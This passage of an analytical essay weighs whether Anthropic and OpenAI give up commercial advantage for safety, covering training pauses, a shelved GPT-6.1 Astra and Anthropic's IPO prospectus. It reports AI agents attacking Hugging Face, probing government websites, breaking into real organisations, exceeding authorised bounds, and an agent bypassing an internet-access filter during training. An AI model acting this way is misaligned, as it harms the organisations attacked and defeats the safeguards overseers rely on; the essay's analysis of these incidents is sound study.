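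The two sides also describe the limits differently. Michael said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. If he is right, Anthropic gave up more than its public account suggests, and its stated reason is incomplete. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, so Anthropic's limits did not keep its technology out of war.

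### Training pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI delayed some of its training after an accident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August, it said that it had paused some *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The pause lasted two weeks and covered work on models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI adds that it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

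Six days after that run started, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, to selected customers. The August pause evidently did not delay Astra's release for long, though it may have delayed later models.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). "Tool-use" means letting a model operate other software, so training without tools may have continued. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing American government websites over the summer.

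OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, though OpenAI itself decides when it is confident. A written condition like this is still better than a fixed date, because training would resume on that date whether or not anything had improved.

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The decision is better evidence of concern for safety than either pause, because no accident involving this model had become public and outsiders could not have known the test results. The delay also came at a bad time commercially, since Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

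Commercial and legal risk could also explain the decision. Few businesses would want a model that goes beyond its instructions working in their systems. After the Hugging Face attack, a second one by a released model would have been very hard to defend in court. The news reached the public through a newspaper, which suggests that OpenAI was not advertising its caution, although companies sometimes brief reporters themselves.

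Anthropic's pause resembles OpenAI's in August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that some of the break-ins had happened months earlier. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so this pause did not prevent a launch either.

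After an accident, people with almost any motive favor a pause. Engineers want to find the fault, lawyers want to limit the damages, and managers want to look responsible. The pauses of August and September therefore show that these companies sometimes slow down, but they are weak evidence of why. Anthropic's disclosure of its own break-ins may be better evidence of its motives than its pause, because admitting the break-ins made the company look less safe. But OpenAI's attack was already in the news, and Anthropic would have looked much worse if somebody else had revealed them later.

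### A prospectus written for investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

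The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's stated objective as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The filing calls this the "Company Purpose", a phrase the Los Angeles Times counted 42 times. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The cover does not rank the three. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters.

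Several claims in the filing link safety and market position. Each can be drawn as an arrow on a causal map, like those Robert Axelrod's coders made from policy documents.

| Anthropic's claim | Effect it describes |
|---|---|
| Safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against rivals without similar constraints | More safety, weaker market position |
| Its success depends in large part on developing the most capable models | Better models, stronger market position |
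| Its models could improve too fast for adequate safety measures | Faster progress, less safety |
| A serious safety incident could bring regulation and damage its reputation | Less safety, weaker market position |
| Its limits on weapons and surveillance have cost it revenue | More safety, less revenue |

The quotation about capability gains comes from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the claim about the most capable models comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic tells investors that safety can both protect and hurt its business. A company that wanted only to attract investors would have stressed the protection and left out the harm.

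These claims do not include Amodei's justification for staying at the frontier, which is that a stronger market position makes AI safer. This omission is not a sign of drift, because a list of risk factors exists to explain how investors could lose money. Even human extinction has to be presented there as a threat to the business. The founders do make the link between market position and safety in their letter at the front of the filing. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

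The filing also helps estimate the cost of a long delay. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would keep some customers, but it would have no new models to sell, and its rivals probably would. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power and other purchases at $895.4 billion. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion.

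But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. It could pay its bills through a pause of several months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because it has promised to buy computing power that it could then hardly use.

### Who could make Anthropic change course

Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's seven founders on most matters, because the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Hart and Zingales expect amoral drift to happen in ordinary public companies when a bidder buys control on the stock market. A bidder who wanted Anthropic to abandon costly safety work could not buy control that way.

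The arrangement gives the founders a great deal of power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can overrule the trust if employees support them. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. If the founders' priorities drift, the people best placed to stop them may need the agreement of employees whose wealth depends on the share price.

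Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, can also make a slowdown difficult without needing votes. Each owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares and resells its models. Their position is much like Microsoft's at OpenAI in 2023, though Anthropic can at least use competition between its suppliers to bargain.

### Would it slow down alone?

As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development has to apply to the whole industry. This is consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause from that policy.

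On the day of the listing, Amodei made what sounds like a stronger promise. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote, "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," and said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that they are safe and will remain under human control. He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and he did not make any of these commitments depend on competitors.

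Amodei's listing-day message, read literally, commits Anthropic to stopping whenever it lacks confidence in a model's safety, even in a close race with a careless rival. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require a delay in that situation. Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic will finish its tests before each launch, which it already promises to do. If he meant more, the company could show it by amending the policy, since the message sets no thresholds and creates no duty to report.

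The conflict is most likely to arise over AI that improves itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its IPO filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to build their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns that new models might then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them. Anthropic has therefore told investors that its business may depend on the development it considers among the most dangerous.

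### How much the warnings are worth

The Los Angeles Times compares the Company Purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". In 2012, eight years after going public, Google paid a record civil penalty to settle privacy charges without admitting wrongdoing. The newspaper points out that an official document cannot guarantee good intentions, though it does not predict that Anthropic will follow the same path. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money to build increasingly independent AI even though it admits that safety work may not keep up.

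Both criticisms are fair. Anthropic can publish 93 pages of risks and still take every one of them. Its duty to balance the Company Purpose against profit is also hard to enforce, because under Delaware law only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue over it, even though the purpose exists to benefit all of humanity.

Securities law gives companies a reason to disclose risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that has clearly described a risk is in a much better legal position if the risk comes true. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's is unusually long, however. SpaceX, which also develops AI, used only 38 pages to list its risks when it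 went public in June.

This reply explains the warnings but makes them weaker evidence of concern for safety. If lawyers would have insisted on them anyway, a company indifferent to safety would have published much the same text. The law does make the factual statements more credible, because a false one could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's claim that its limits on military use cost it revenue therefore deserves more trust in a prospectus than in a press release.

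Investors who bought shares after reading the warning that safety measures may slow the company down will also find it hard to complain when Anthropic delays a model. Managers therefore have one less excuse for not choosing safety, though the warning does not oblige them to choose it.

Candour can also hurt a developer. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned group cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of AI in urging the appeals court not to rehear the company's case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warns investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

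Contrary to most critics, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic adjusted its account to suit investors. That would show that the company thought too much concern for safety would put some of them off, though adjusting the account would not by itself be drift.

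### Facts that would separate the motives

The most useful missing documents are those managers read before making these decisions. Anthropic's refusal was a strong signal of commitment to its stated safety objectives if its leaders expected in February to lose billions of dollars and gain little public sympathy, but a weak one if an adviser had told them that the Pentagon would probably back down and that the dispute would help them recruit. Anthropic has not published any estimate of these consequences.

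An investigator would want to know what ended each pause. OpenAI started its largest training run on 28 August. If a test result from that week showed that the new controls worked, that would suggest OpenAI chose the date for safety reasons. If OpenAI had always planned to start the run at the end of August, it would suggest the company gave up almost nothing by pausing. The same question applies to Anthropic's training environments, and will apply to GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI ever releases it.

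Sacrifices that a company never expected anyone to hear about would be even better evidence. A developer that cares only about its reputation has no reason to cancel a promising training run in secret. The evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit could record such decisions and later report how many there were. They could also record cases where a company skipped a precaution and no outsider would have noticed.

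Cases in which being safe made a company look unsafe would also help. For example, a developer might discover a serious flaw in a model it has already praised in public, one that nobody outside the company could have found. Fixing the flaw quietly would protect the company's reputation, while publishing it would help rivals check their own models for the same flaw. A company that regularly publishes such discoveries probably cares about more than how safe it looks.

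As a public company, Anthropic must now also update its risk factors every year for the same kind of reader. Investigators can compare successive versions, as they already do with its safety policy, and should check whether Anthropic keeps the sentence about safety slowing its progress and whether it can give examples. The most valuable example would be a decision to hold back automated AI research while a rival went ahead, which could cost Anthropic far more than its military contracts did.
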